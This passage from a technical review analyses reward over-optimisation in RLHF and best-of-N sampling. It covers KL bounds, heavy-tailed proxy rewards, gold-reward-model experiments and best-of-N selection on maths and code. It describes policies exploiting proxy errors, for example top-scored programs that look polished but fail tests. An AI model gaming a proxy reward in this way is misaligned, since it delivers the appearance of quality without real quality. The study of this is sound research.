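The second threshold is also much too low, because of an approximation in the proof. Hsu and colleagues expand the exponential weight in powers of the shortfall in proxy reward and drop every power above the second. For large κ, however, the average of the m-th power is about 1/(mκ), so all the powers contribute at the same order. Keeping them all reduces the bold rule's penalty at λ = 0.1 by a factor of more than 20. The bold rule then has the better bound for errors up to about 0.5, which would mean a very poor proxy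 on a scale from 0 to 1. This bound therefore does not explain why Best-of-Tails did well in the paper's experiments.

A simpler calculation suggests the opposite, that entering a large region is safer. When the output is restricted to a region of mass m, the average error is at most the root-mean-square error over all outputs divided by √m. The multiplier 1/√m is about 1.4 for a region that holds half of all outputs and 100 for one that holds a ten-thousandth of them.

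With best-of-N, the multiplier is about √(N/2) for any b, but the gain in proxy reward depends on b. If the root-mean-square error is 0.01, the bound on the loss is lowest at N of about 43 for b = 1, 240 for b = 10 and 28 for b = 50. By this bound, the best N does not steadily rise or fall with the size of the region, because a few drafts achieve most of the possible gain when the region is large, and each extra draft gains too little to justify the added risk when it is tiny.

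### Heavy tails under a KL penalty

Heavy tails in the usual sense are more dangerous for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty than for best-of-N. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) restates a 2024 result by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso known as catastrophic Goodhart. If the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, some policies have arbitrarily high average proxy reward at arbitrarily small KL divergence from that policy.

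For example, suppose the probability of a score above t is exp(−√t), and the policy shifts a fraction a of its outputs to scores above t. This adds about a·√t nats of KL divergence from the original policy and raises the average score by at least about a·t. With t = 1 million and a = 0.0001, the divergence is 0.1 nats and the average score rises by 100. With t = 100 million and a = 0.00001, the divergence is the same but the average score rises by 1,000. The true reward hardly changes in either case, because the policy has shifted at most one output in 10,000.

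The standard solution to the penalised problem also fails with such a tail, because its exp(r/β) weights have an infinite sum for every β.

Best-of-N can reach such extreme scores only by drawing them. In the example, its winning score grows like (log N)², to about 21 at N = 100 and 85 at N = 10,000, where its KL divergence is 8.2 nats. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that if the tails are no heavier than exp(−t^θ), up to constants, the proxy reward of best-of-N grows at most like (log N)^(1/θ). The bound does not cover Student's t errors, whose tails are heavier than this for every θ.

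It also limits only the proxy reward. Gui and colleagues showed that best-of-N still eventually loses all its gain in true reward when errors are independent and heavy-tailed. This happens even while its proxy reward is rising slowly. For reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues suggest replacing KL with a Rényi divergence, which penalises large probability ratios more severely. This bounds the proxy reward for a given divergence, but again guarantees nothing about true reward.

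The difference between the two methods comes largely from the scale of the raw scores. Khalaf and colleagues first convert scores to ranks between 0 and 1, then consider a version of best-of-N that generates one draft plus a Poisson-distributed number of further drafts. At the same average rank, this version's KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the minimum, which exponential weighting achieves. If training uses ranks, heavy tails in the raw scores therefore cannot separate the two methods, though a fault among the top-ranked outputs would still affect both.

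### Information in the proxy

A proxy may also fail because it contains too little information about the true reward. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent that knows its environment and perfectly maximises a proxy defined on outcomes. They ask how many bits about the true reward the proxy must contain for the agent's average true reward to reach a safety threshold.

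The lower bound on the number of bits the proxy must contain is the KL divergence between two coin flips, divided by p. The first coin comes up heads with a probability equal to the safety threshold, and the second with a probability slightly above the average true reward from maximising an arbitrary objective. The divisor p is the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. If the heads probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01, the KL divergence is 2.3 bits, so with p at one in a million, the proxy must contain at least 2.3 million bits.

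The factor 1/p arises because the environment may rule out a safe outcome, so identifying just one is not enough. In a simplified proof, Marklund and colleagues divide the outcomes into 1/p groups, only one of which is attainable. The designer must specify the proxy without knowing which group that is. The outcome that the proxy scores highest in each group must therefore usually be safe, which requires a few bits of information per group.

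For a language model answering one fixed prompt, every answer is attainable, so p is 1 and the bound is a trivial 2.3 bits. The bound becomes substantial over many prompts. If the environment is a prompt drawn from a million equally likely ones, and an outcome is a prompt together with its answer, then p is one in a million. Since each preference comparison provides at most one bit, a safe proxy would need at least 2.3 million comparisons. Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger figures for agents, as illustrations rather than measurements. Specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

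The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, which is the opposite of a Lipschitz condition because nothing learned about one outcome applies to another. A second theorem allows outcomes to form clusters with the same reward, and p then becomes the probability of reaching a cluster. Generalisation helps if an agent can reach some clusters much more often than any single outcome. Marklund and colleagues doubt that it would help much, because similar outcomes may be attainable in the same environments, which would make a cluster hardly easier to reach than one of its members.

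A proxy with very little information can still be useful under limited optimisation pressure. Marklund and colleagues start from the policies that do best on average without any knowledge of the environment or the true reward, and penalise KL divergence from them. They prove that, for any positive number of bits, some proxy containing at most that many improves on these policies at some positive optimisation pressure. The only condition is that some of the starting policies are sometimes better than others in the actual environment. The theorem guarantees that a suitable proxy exists, but a particular reward model may not be one.

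## Experiments with a large reward model standing in for the truth

Plotting true reward against optimisation pressure requires quality judgements for many thousands of outputs, which would be slow and expensive to collect from people. Researchers therefore use a large reward model, called the gold reward model, and treat its scores as the true reward. They label pairs of answers with the gold model, train a smaller proxy on those labels, and track the gold scores of the outputs the proxy selects. These experiments leave out any difference between the gold model and human judgement. Since both reward models are language models, they may also share mistakes that a person would notice.

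### The curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues established this design in 2022 with models from the GPT-3 family. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote the answers. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and the researchers kept a tenth of these pairs for testing. They rescaled the gold scores so that the reference policy averaged 0 and the scores had a variance of 1.

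The average gold score rose and then fell as the KL divergence K increased. Two formulas fitted the curves:

- For best-of-N, the gold score was α√K − βK.
- For reinforcement learning, it was √K · (α − β log √K).

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The best-of-N curve peaks at √K = α/(2β), at a height of α²/(4β). For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score would peak at 1.25 when K = 6.25 nats and return to zero at 25 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at K = 0, so it cannot hold for very small K, but the alternatives that Gao and colleagues tried extrapolated worse.

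Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6 nats. It also predicted scores well when they tested it with 60,000 drafts, or about 10 nats. With larger proxies, the score from the large reward model peaked higher, and the formula's constants changed roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α worked for every proxy size.

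More preference data also helped, but the improvement followed no simple formula. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped considerably, but training four times on the same comparisons did not help. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same K.

We would expect the √K term if rewards were roughly Gaussian, because the best of N Gaussian draws lies about √(2K) standard deviations above the mean. Independent Gaussian errors in the proxy cannot explain the later fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the βK term mainly to optimised outputs that differ from the proxy's training data. They inferred this from the shape of the curves and did not measure the difference directly.

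The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and the gold score on a single prompt can fall and then rise again. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 drafts by proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was an answer about tornadoes, with a gold score of −0.34, and the best of 30,000 was about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55.

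Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N, and K grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. The two methods looked more alike in plots of gold score against proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

### Penalties and support

Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty made training settle at a smaller K, much as stopping early would. At the same K, runs with a penalty had higher proxy scores than runs without one, but no higher gold scores. The researchers warned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings.

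Later sources disagree with the earlier finding about the penalty. Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given K, though training may take longer to get there. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) found that tuning the penalty raised the gold score of PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for this task.

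It may also be a mistake to measure distance from the reference policy. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) instead discourages outputs that the reward model's training data do not support. This avoided over-optimisation at larger K than a KL penalty could. The covering argument also supports this approach, because a policy can move far from the reference while staying close to labelled outputs.

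Methods without a separate reward model produce similar curves. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used three such methods to train models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. Win rates generally rose and then fell as K increased, although the largest model showed little or no fall under one of the methods. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but so did a quadratic in √K, the form they had found for best-of-N. *RePO* (2025) reports a similar rise and fall for two newer models as the strictness of data filtering in training changed.

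### How the peak grows with preference data

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed a formula for preference data, which the earlier work lacked. Under this formula, the achievable gain in true reward grows like √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy.

They derived it from a model in which responses have no positions. The true rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses admissible as answers, regardless of their rewards. Someone chooses M pairs to compare without knowing the rewards, and a policy then uses the results to pick an answer. Its average gain over the reference policy is at most

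σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The proof gives one limit in terms of K and another in terms of M, and the smaller one applies. The reference policy's choice does not depend on the rewards, so the reward of its answer is an ordinary Gaussian draw. A general inequality limits how far the average of a quantity can rise when its distribution moves by K nats. For a Gaussian reward, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

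The other limit depends on how many admissible responses have been compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of these are admissible for a given prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so its expected reward stays at the average. The policy can at best pick the best admissible response among those compared. The limit follows because the largest of n independent Gaussian draws is on average at most σ√(2 log n) above the mean. The extra 1 covers prompts for which no compared response is admissible.

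The second limit rises very slowly with the number of comparisons. If p = 1, it is 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by 37%.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to the upper bound. They rank √(2M) responses completely by comparing every pair, which comes to 774 responses when M = 300,000. The policy draws about e^K of the admissible ones at random and returns the highest-ranked. When K and M are large, its gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound. Noisy labels give the same law with a different constant, because the share of comparisons a response wins still roughly indicates its rank.

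### The experiment and its fits

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A separate language model with 4 billion parameters wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 training prompts, and the researchers divided these into 300 pairs per prompt. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts.

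They then generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy they tried best-of-N with N up to 8,192, which corresponds to about 8 nats, and recorded the highest average gold score at any N. They fitted a straight line to these peaks as a function of √log M, and did the same for three alternatives. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, the fits were:

| Peak gain as a linear function of | R² |
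|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. The difference between √log M and log M is too small to matter for this proxy. For the two larger proxies with noise-free labels, √log M fit significantly better than log M, with an R² of 0.989 for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy and 0.972 for the largest. The results were almost the same when the researchers replaced best-of-N with exponential weighting, the ideal form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

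In the noisy runs, the gold model's scores set only the probability of each label, and 33.6% of the labels differed from the noise-free ones. Under best-of-N, √log M fitted slightly worse than log M for the smallest proxy (R² of 0.951 against 0.954) and slightly better for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy (0.963 against 0.957). In a separate experiment with a gold model, Khalaf and colleagues found that over-optimisation became more pronounced when 25% of the labels were noisy, and more apparent with less training data.

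Because Aouad and colleagues chose the best N for each M, these fits test how the gain depends on log M but not on K. The theory predicts a plateau rather than a fall. The proxy in their proof gives each response its expected true reward given the labels, so any policy's average proxy reward equals its average true reward, and raising one cannot lower the other. The theory can therefore explain the height of the peak, but the decline after it must come from errors the theory leaves out.

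### Independent draws or smooth rewards

Aouad and colleagues conclude that reward optimisation resembles a choice among independent Gaussian draws. Distances between answers may still matter, because the experiment itself relied on similarity.

Each labelled response appeared in only one comparison. If the rewards were independent, the only information in the labels would be which half of the responses had each beaten one random opponent. All the winners would look equally good, with an expected reward σ/√π (about 0.56σ) above the average. Collecting more data of this kind could not raise the gain above that value.

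The test answers were also new and responded to new prompts, so a proxy that treated all responses as unrelated would have no information about them. The proxies must have improved with M by generalising from labelled answers to similar ones. The theory represents this generalisation only through p, the chance that a labelled response is also admissible for another prompt.

If M labelled outputs cover a D-dimensional space evenly, the distance to the nearest one shrinks like M^(−1/D). If the reward is also smooth, the bound on the proxy's error shrinks with that distance until it reaches the error on the labelled outputs. If that bound were tight, the peak gain would be G − c · M^(−1/D) for some constants G and c.

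We compared this curve with √log M by computing both at ten values of M, spaced as in the experiment, and fitting one as a linear function of the other. The R² is 0.985 for D = 5 and above 0.9999 for D = 18. For much larger D, the curve approaches log M, which has an R² of 0.998 with √log M. An experiment whose best fit has an R² of 0.992 therefore cannot tell independent draws apart from a smooth reward in 18 dimensions.

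More data would separate the two curves only slowly. The smooth reward's curve must eventually level off, whereas √log M keeps growing. But if the curves for D = 18 agree at 600 and at 300,000 comparisons, the gap between them at 3 billion is only about an eighth of the rise between 600 and 300,000.

The growth exponent b can be used to make a similar comparison for K. With perfect scoring, the shortfall of a bounded reward shrinks like exp(−K/b), while Gaussian rewards keep growing like √K. The table shows what share of its gain at 8,192 drafts each curve reaches with fewer drafts.

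| Curve | 10 drafts | 100 drafts | 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| √K | 42% | 67% | 86% |
| Bounded, b = 2 | 60% | 88% | 97% |
| Bounded, b = 5 | 38% | 69% | 88% |
| Bounded, b = 10 | 30% | 59% | 83% |
| Bounded, b = 50 | 24% | 51% | 77% |

With a large b, the upper limit has no visible effect within 8 nats, because the reward is still far below it. But the gain then grows almost in proportion to K, so its curve is noticeably straighter than √K. A moderate b of about 5 matches √K most closely. From 8,192 to 60,000 drafts, the √K curve would rise by another 12% and the bounded curve with b = 5 by 7%. By 20 nats the increases would be 58% and 20%, but best-of-N would need more than a billion drafts to get there.

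The shape of the score distribution gives some further evidence. Aouad and colleagues found that the gold scores for each of four test prompts had a longer tail of low scores than of high ones, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22. A Gaussian has a skewness of 0. A power law with b = 5 over the whole range of rewards would have a skewness of about +1.2, which is even further from the measured values. However, the growth exponent describes only the outputs close to the maximum, and the rest of the distribution can have any shape.

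Gao and colleagues also found that the proxy score under best-of-N was slightly concave as a function of √K, whereas exactly Gaussian scores would make it slightly convex. This concavity does not look like the effect of an upper limit on the scores, because the curve bent at low K and later became roughly straight, while a curve approaching a limit would bend most at high K.

Three other measurements would separate these accounts better than simply adding data:

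- One could fix M and place the labelled answers either close to the test answers or far from them. The covering argument allows a larger error when they are far away, while the independent-draws theory has no notion of closeness.
- One could fit the whole curve for each M, and not just its peak. The independent-draws theory puts the useful limit on K at about log(pM), so the best N should grow roughly in proportion to M.
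- One could select answers by gold score, which removes the proxy's error, and then compare √K with the bounded curves separately for each prompt. Averaging over prompts with different values of b could hide the difference.

### Fresh labels on optimised outputs

Reward modelling is closer to a bandit problem when the gold model keeps labelling outputs from the latest policy. Aouad and colleagues' theory does not cover this case, because it assumes the pairs are chosen without any information about the rewards.

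Gao and colleagues had predicted the effect of such labels from their formula for reinforcement learning. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that √K adds up across rounds. Then k rounds stretch the curve by a factor of k in both √K and gold score. Four rounds would therefore make the peak four times as high and move it to 16 times the KL divergence.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained a 410-million-parameter language model against a 70-million-parameter proxy over four rounds of RLHF. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled answers to 1,000 instructions. In the first round, the gold score collapsed and became negative when K exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth round it stayed positive even at high K, provided that each round of training started again from the original language model.

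The improvement was much smaller than the formula predicts. Gains flattened after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. The assumption of constant α and β therefore seems too optimistic, at least for models this small.

Training the proxy on the labels from all rounds gave the best results, but it also used more data. A proxy trained only on the latest round's labels had no more data than the first proxy, yet it also avoided the collapse. So the location of the labels matters as well as their number, as the covering argument would lead us to expect. Comparing the latest-round proxy with the first is the closest these experiments come to the fixed-M comparison suggested above.

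Fresh labels did not correct a policy that had already over-optimised. When Wolf and colleagues continued training from the previous round's policy, its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. By then the policy's outputs had become less varied, so later training had a narrower range of outputs to learn from.

Ackermann and colleagues tried to get a similar benefit without new labels. They retrained the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to answers that the current policy was more likely to write. With a 1-billion-parameter language model, three rounds of retraining raised the win rate on a summarisation task from 62.9% to 73.6%, as judged by an 8-billion-parameter gold model.

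Much of that gain probably came from another change: after each round, they measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a single comparison run, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The reweighting was also very mild. To reduce the variance of the weights, they raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a millionfold difference in weight into one of about 1.4%. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that old labels can replace fresh ones.

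Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment with fresh labels in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained a language model with 9 billion parameters and used a much larger reward model, itself trained on human preferences, to simulate human choices. An offline method collected all its labels on answers from the original model, while an online method collected labels in batches of 64 on answers from the current policy and updated both the proxy and the policy after each batch.

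Another version also chose which answers to compare. It drew 16 answers to each prompt and used 100 small networks attached to the proxy to predict which of any two the simulated human would prefer. It then requested a label for the pair on which the predictions varied most. This resembles the confidence radius in the zooming algorithm, since both steer measurements towards options with uncertain values.

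With fewer than 20,000 labels, this version matched the win rate that the offline method reached with 200,000. The offline method had already kept its best checkpoint, as judged on separate prompts, so fresh, well-chosen labels raised the peak win rate rather than only preventing a late decline.

However, fresh labels alone did not prevent performance from falling. Asghari and colleagues report that the performance of earlier online methods collapsed after some number of batches. They prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to every training signal, which makes the policy slightly more likely to repeat any answer used in training. Since this remedy does not change the labels, the collapse may have come from unstable training rather than errors in the proxy. The grader's errors are a more likely cause in Ye and Benton's experiments, where fresh numerical scores also failed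 to stop the decline.

Asghari and colleagues fitted their win rates with the formula 1 − 0.5 · (M/a)^(−c), where a and c are constants. This has the same form as the smooth-reward prediction, with c in place of 1/D. However, a win rate cannot exceed 1, so it has to level off even if the gold score keeps rising, and the matching form is therefore not evidence for smoothness. They also used the formula to project that a million online labels would match a billion offline ones. That projection goes far beyond their 200,000 training prompts and depends on the curve keeping the same shape.

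## Experiments on answers that can be checked

A program can compare the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run code against a set of tests. The true reward of an answer is then 1 or 0, and the near-optimal region of the true reward is the set of correct answers. Researchers can generate a large pool of answers to each problem, score them with a reward model, and work out how often best-of-N would pick a correct one for any N up to the size of the pool. They can also look at the highest-scoring answers to see what is in the proxy's near-optimal region.

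### How often extra drafts do harm

Gui and colleagues began with simulated scores, for which they knew how the errors behaved. They drew true rewards uniformly from an interval, added nine different kinds of error, and set the correlation between score and true reward at six levels from 0.5 to 0.95. For each of the 54 combinations, they simulated 20,000 sets of 512 drafts. They counted the true reward as falling only if the 95% confidence interval for the drop between its peak and N = 512 lay above zero. The true reward fell in 24 combinations, kept rising in 20, and was flat or inconclusive in the other 10.

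All 24 falls came from Student's t errors with 6 or fewer degrees of freedom. A better proxy delayed the fall and made it smaller. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from N = 12 to N = 32 and reduced the fall from 0.50 to 0.30.

To get real scores, Gui and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter language model write 256 answers to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500 and the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K. Four reward models scored every answer twice, once with the question and once without it, which gave 16 conditions. Accuracy clearly fell in only one of these, in which the reward model Tulu-3 8B scored the MATH-500 answers without the questions. Accuracy there peaked at N = 4 and was 6.0 percentage points lower at N = 256 (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8 points).

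They also used PPE, a public collection with 32 answers to each prompt. It covers maths, graduate-level science (GPQA), general knowledge, instruction following and Python programming (MBPP+). Thirteen reward models on five tasks gave 65 pairs. In each pair, Gui and colleagues compared the accuracy of the four highest-scoring answers with the average accuracy of all 32. The top four were worse than average in only six pairs, all of them in programming:

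| Reward model | Correct program outscores incorrect one | Best N | Accuracy lost between best N and N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling-7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 points |

Only Eurus-7B showed a statistically clear rise followed by a fall. The last four models usually score an incorrect program higher than a correct one, so choosing between even two drafts gives worse results than using one. These models rank poorly in general, which an ordinary accuracy test would reveal.

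Hsu and colleagues observed over-optimisation much more often. They used three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and four reward models with 1.4 to 8 billion. They generated 4,096 answers per prompt and tried N up to 1,024 on GSM8K, on harder maths problems, and on college maths and chemistry questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. In many of these combinations, accuracy under best-of-N rose and then fell as N increased.

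The choice of reward model probably explains part of the disagreement. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, tested the same four reward models with 20,000 answers per prompt. On GSM8K, best-of-8,192 lowered the accuracy of the language model Phi-3-Mini by 5.6% with the smallest reward model, OASST, and raised it by 13.1% with the largest, ArmoRM. Gui and colleagues used newer reward models, smaller N and a strict statistical test in their maths experiments, all of which make a fall in accuracy less likely to appear.

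### The answers with the highest scores

In the Tulu experiment, the reward model scored the same 128,000 answers with and without the questions, so only their ranking changed. The top 1% of answers by score were 5.4 points more accurate than average with the questions and 3.1 points less accurate than average without them. Both regions have a mass of 0.01 by definition, so mass cannot explain this difference in accuracy.

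The missing questions may not have caused the failure. When Gui and colleagues replaced each question with a note that it had been omitted, or with a question from another problem, the fall was no longer statistically clear. In the condition that failed, they had also presented the answer as if the user had written it, which may have confused the reward model. The answers it ranked highest in that condition tended to be short and have few equations, and were less likely than others to contain a marked final answer.

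The faulty programs at the top of the MBPP+ rankings looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs, and more likely to be valid Python, to define the required function and to include explanatory text. But they were 13 percentage points less likely to include examples or checks of their own output.

A reward model can also be safe with one language model and unsafe with another. The top four programs according to Eurus-7B were 13.0 points more accurate than average when Llama-3-8B wrote them, and 12.7 points less accurate than average when Claude 3 Haiku did.

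### Estimating the growth exponent

The closest thing to a direct measurement of the growth exponent b comes from Hsu and colleagues, who estimated κ = 1/b separately for each prompt. They scaled the proxy rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and used the Hill estimator, a standard tool for studying extreme values:

1. Sort the answers by shortfall, measured from a proxy reward of 1.
2. Take the K answers with the smallest shortfalls, and use the shortfall of the next answer as a cutoff.
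3. For each of the K answers, take the logarithm of the cutoff divided by its shortfall. The average of these logarithms is the estimate of κ.

This works because of the power law. If the mass within ε of the maximum is Cε^b, then a fraction exp(−bt) of the answers with shortfalls below the cutoff have shortfalls less than exp(−t) times the cutoff. The logarithms of the cutoff divided by each shortfall therefore follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/b. For example, suppose the three best answers have shortfalls of 0.20, 0.22 and 0.23, and the fourth, which sets the cutoff, has 0.25. The logarithms are 0.22, 0.13 and 0.08, so their mean κ is about 0.145 and b is about 6.9.

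Hsu and colleagues applied the estimator to 1,024 answers for each of 500 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. They set K to 32, the square root of the number of answers. They report "significant diversity" between prompts but plot the estimates without stating their range. The only related number they give is the pivot, 0.1, which is the value of κ at which their selection rule is halfway between bold and cautious. In their other experiments the pivot is the median estimate. If that is also true here, the median b is about 10, and halving the shortfall in proxy reward takes about a thousand times as many answers.

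Some of this variation must be sampling error. The standard error of the estimate is about κ/√K, or 18% for K = 32, so prompts with a true b of 10 would mostly give estimates between 7 and 15. Hsu and colleagues warn that the estimates can be very noisy with fewer than 50 answers, and misleading when the score distribution has several peaks.

The choice of ceiling matters even more. Most reward models give raw scores with no natural upper limit, so someone has to decide which score counts as 1. If the highest attainable score in the example were 0.85 instead of 1, the four shortfalls would be 0.05, 0.07, 0.08 and 0.10. The estimate of b would fall from 6.9 to 2.4, although the answers and their ranking would be the same.

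Scores may have no reachable maximum. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined the scores of partial or complete solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a difficult maths contest. The distributions were skewed and had several peaks, but in all nine additional examples a Gaussian curve closely fitted the top 20% of scores. A Gaussian has no upper limit, so it has no true growth exponent.

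One can avoid choosing a ceiling by fitting a more general curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to the scores above a high threshold. Its shape parameter ξ is negative if the scores have an upper limit, zero if their tail is exponential and positive if it is heavy. When ξ is negative, b = −1/ξ, so a b of 10 corresponds to ξ = −0.1. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) gives the standard error of ξ as about (1 + ξ)/√n for n scores above the threshold. For ξ = −0.1 and 32 scores, the standard error is 0.16, which is far too large to tell whether a ceiling exists. Reducing it to 0.05, so that −0.1 is two standard errors from zero, would take about 320 scores above the threshold.

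### Region size and the rise in proxy reward

For best-of-N, it follows from arithmetic that the size of the near-optimal region determines how fast proxy reward rises. Experiments can settle whether one number, b, summarises the distribution of scores well enough.

We can calculate a local growth exponent for Gaussian scores by placing an artificial ceiling above them. With the ceiling six standard deviations above the mean, the exponent stays between about 8 and 10 for scores one to four standard deviations above the mean. Best-of-N reaches these scores with roughly six to 30,000 drafts, so over this practical range of N a power law with b near 10 would be hard to distinguish from a Gaussian. With the ceiling at eight standard deviations, however, the exponent runs from about 11 to 17, so a measured b depends as much on the assumed ceiling as on the answers.

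A stricter test would estimate b from a few hundred answers and use it to predict the highest score among several thousand, but none of these papers reports such a test. Yano and colleagues fitted many standard distributions to the scores of correct and incorrect answers, and skewed ones generally fitted better than the Gaussian. However, none of the distributions they compared has an upper limit, so the fits do not test the power law.

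### Region size and the fall in true reward

The evidence is mostly against the idea that the region's size also determines when true reward falls. Gui and colleagues split the prompts for each of their 65 pairs into two halves. If the top four answers were worse than average on one half, they chose the cap on N that gave the highest accuracy there and tested it on the other half. Across the six programming pairs that met this condition, the caps raised accuracy by 9.2 points compared with N = 32. The average gain over all 65 pairs was 0.85 points. A gentler rule that picks answers at random but favours high ranks did about equally well.

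The experiments also tested which measurements predict where a cap will help. A clear benefit appeared in nine of the 130 halves, eight in programming and one in GPQA. The accuracy of the top four answers ranked a half that benefited above one that did not 98% of the time, and accuracy in comparing pairs did so 97% of the time. The spread of the highest scores, which requires no labels, did so only 36% of the time (95% interval 13% to 59%), so it was no better than guessing. This spread differs from b, but both are calculated from the scores alone.

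The size of another region, the set of correct answers, does matter. Huang and colleagues measure how well the reference policy covers good answers with a coverage coefficient C. To calculate C, they take the ratio of each output's probability under an ideal policy to its probability under the reference policy, and average this ratio over the ideal policy's outputs. If the ideal policy is the reference policy restricted to correct answers, C is 1 divided by the share of the reference policy's answers that are correct. They prove that, when C is at least 16, no selection method can guarantee a loss of true reward below ε√C/4, where ε is the proxy's root-mean-square error. If 5% of answers are correct and ε is 0.1, this bound is 0.11.

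For best-of-N, their bound is lowest when N is roughly C·log(1/ε). Ignoring constants, a problem where 1% of answers are correct therefore warrants 50 times as many drafts as one where 50% are correct. But the bound is a worst-case guarantee, and nobody can calculate C or ε from the scores because both depend on true quality.

Huang and colleagues also proposed a pessimistic alternative to best-of-N. It ignores answers below a score cutoff and picks one of the others at random, with a probability that increases linearly above the cutoff. A setting β limits how strongly the method can favour high scores, so drawing more answers does not increase the pressure indefinitely. For Phi-3-Mini, each cell gives the percentage change in accuracy under the pessimistic method, followed by the change under best-of-8,192:

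| Task | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.9, −5.6 | 5.6, 4.1 | 12.0, 12.1 | 12.4, 13.1 |
| MMLU | −0.7, −5.6 | 14.3, 7.6 | 24.5, 25.4 | 21.1, 16.2 |
| MATH | 3.4, 3.3 | 18.4, 15.4 | 41.5, 41.7 | 26.7, 21.7 |

The margins of error are about 1 on GSM8K, 4 on MATH and 5 to 6 on MMLU, so the only clear difference is for OASST on GSM8K. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for it but did not tune N for best-of-N. They suspect that the differences are small because every answer is either right or wrong. In that case the ideal policy makes every correct answer more likely by the same factor, and their theory predicts that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to optimal.

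The experiments of Hsu and colleagues seem to give more support to a link between region size and over-optimisation. Their method, Best-of-Tails, becomes more cautious when κ is high. In several combinations it reached higher accuracy than best-of-N or a purely cautious rule, and it avoided the fall in accuracy at large N. Results were similar on AlpacaFarm, where another reward model stood in for the true reward.

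However, the method would limit over-optimisation even if κ carried no information about errors. When a prompt is at the pivot and the steering temperature is low, the method picks each answer with probability roughly proportional to the square of its proxy reward. If the power law with b = 10 held over the whole range of scores, the average proxy reward would be the same as for best-of-8, however many drafts the method drew. The cautious rule, as Hsu and colleagues write it, has no cutoff and would match only best-of-3. A fairer test would apply one fixed intermediate rule to every prompt, but their additional experiments vary only the temperature and the pivot.

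### Stopping without labels

Yano and colleagues tried to predict the fall from scores in another way. They scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model, covering maths, formal proofs and programming, with six reward models. Their stopping rule works as follows:

1. After at least 32 drafts, fit two overlapping Gaussian curves to the scores.
2. Assume that the curve with the higher mean represents the correct answers.
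3. If the other curve is wider, calculate the crossover n* at which the highest incorrect score should catch up with the highest correct one.
4. Stop once the number of drafts reaches n*, and return the answer with the highest score so far.

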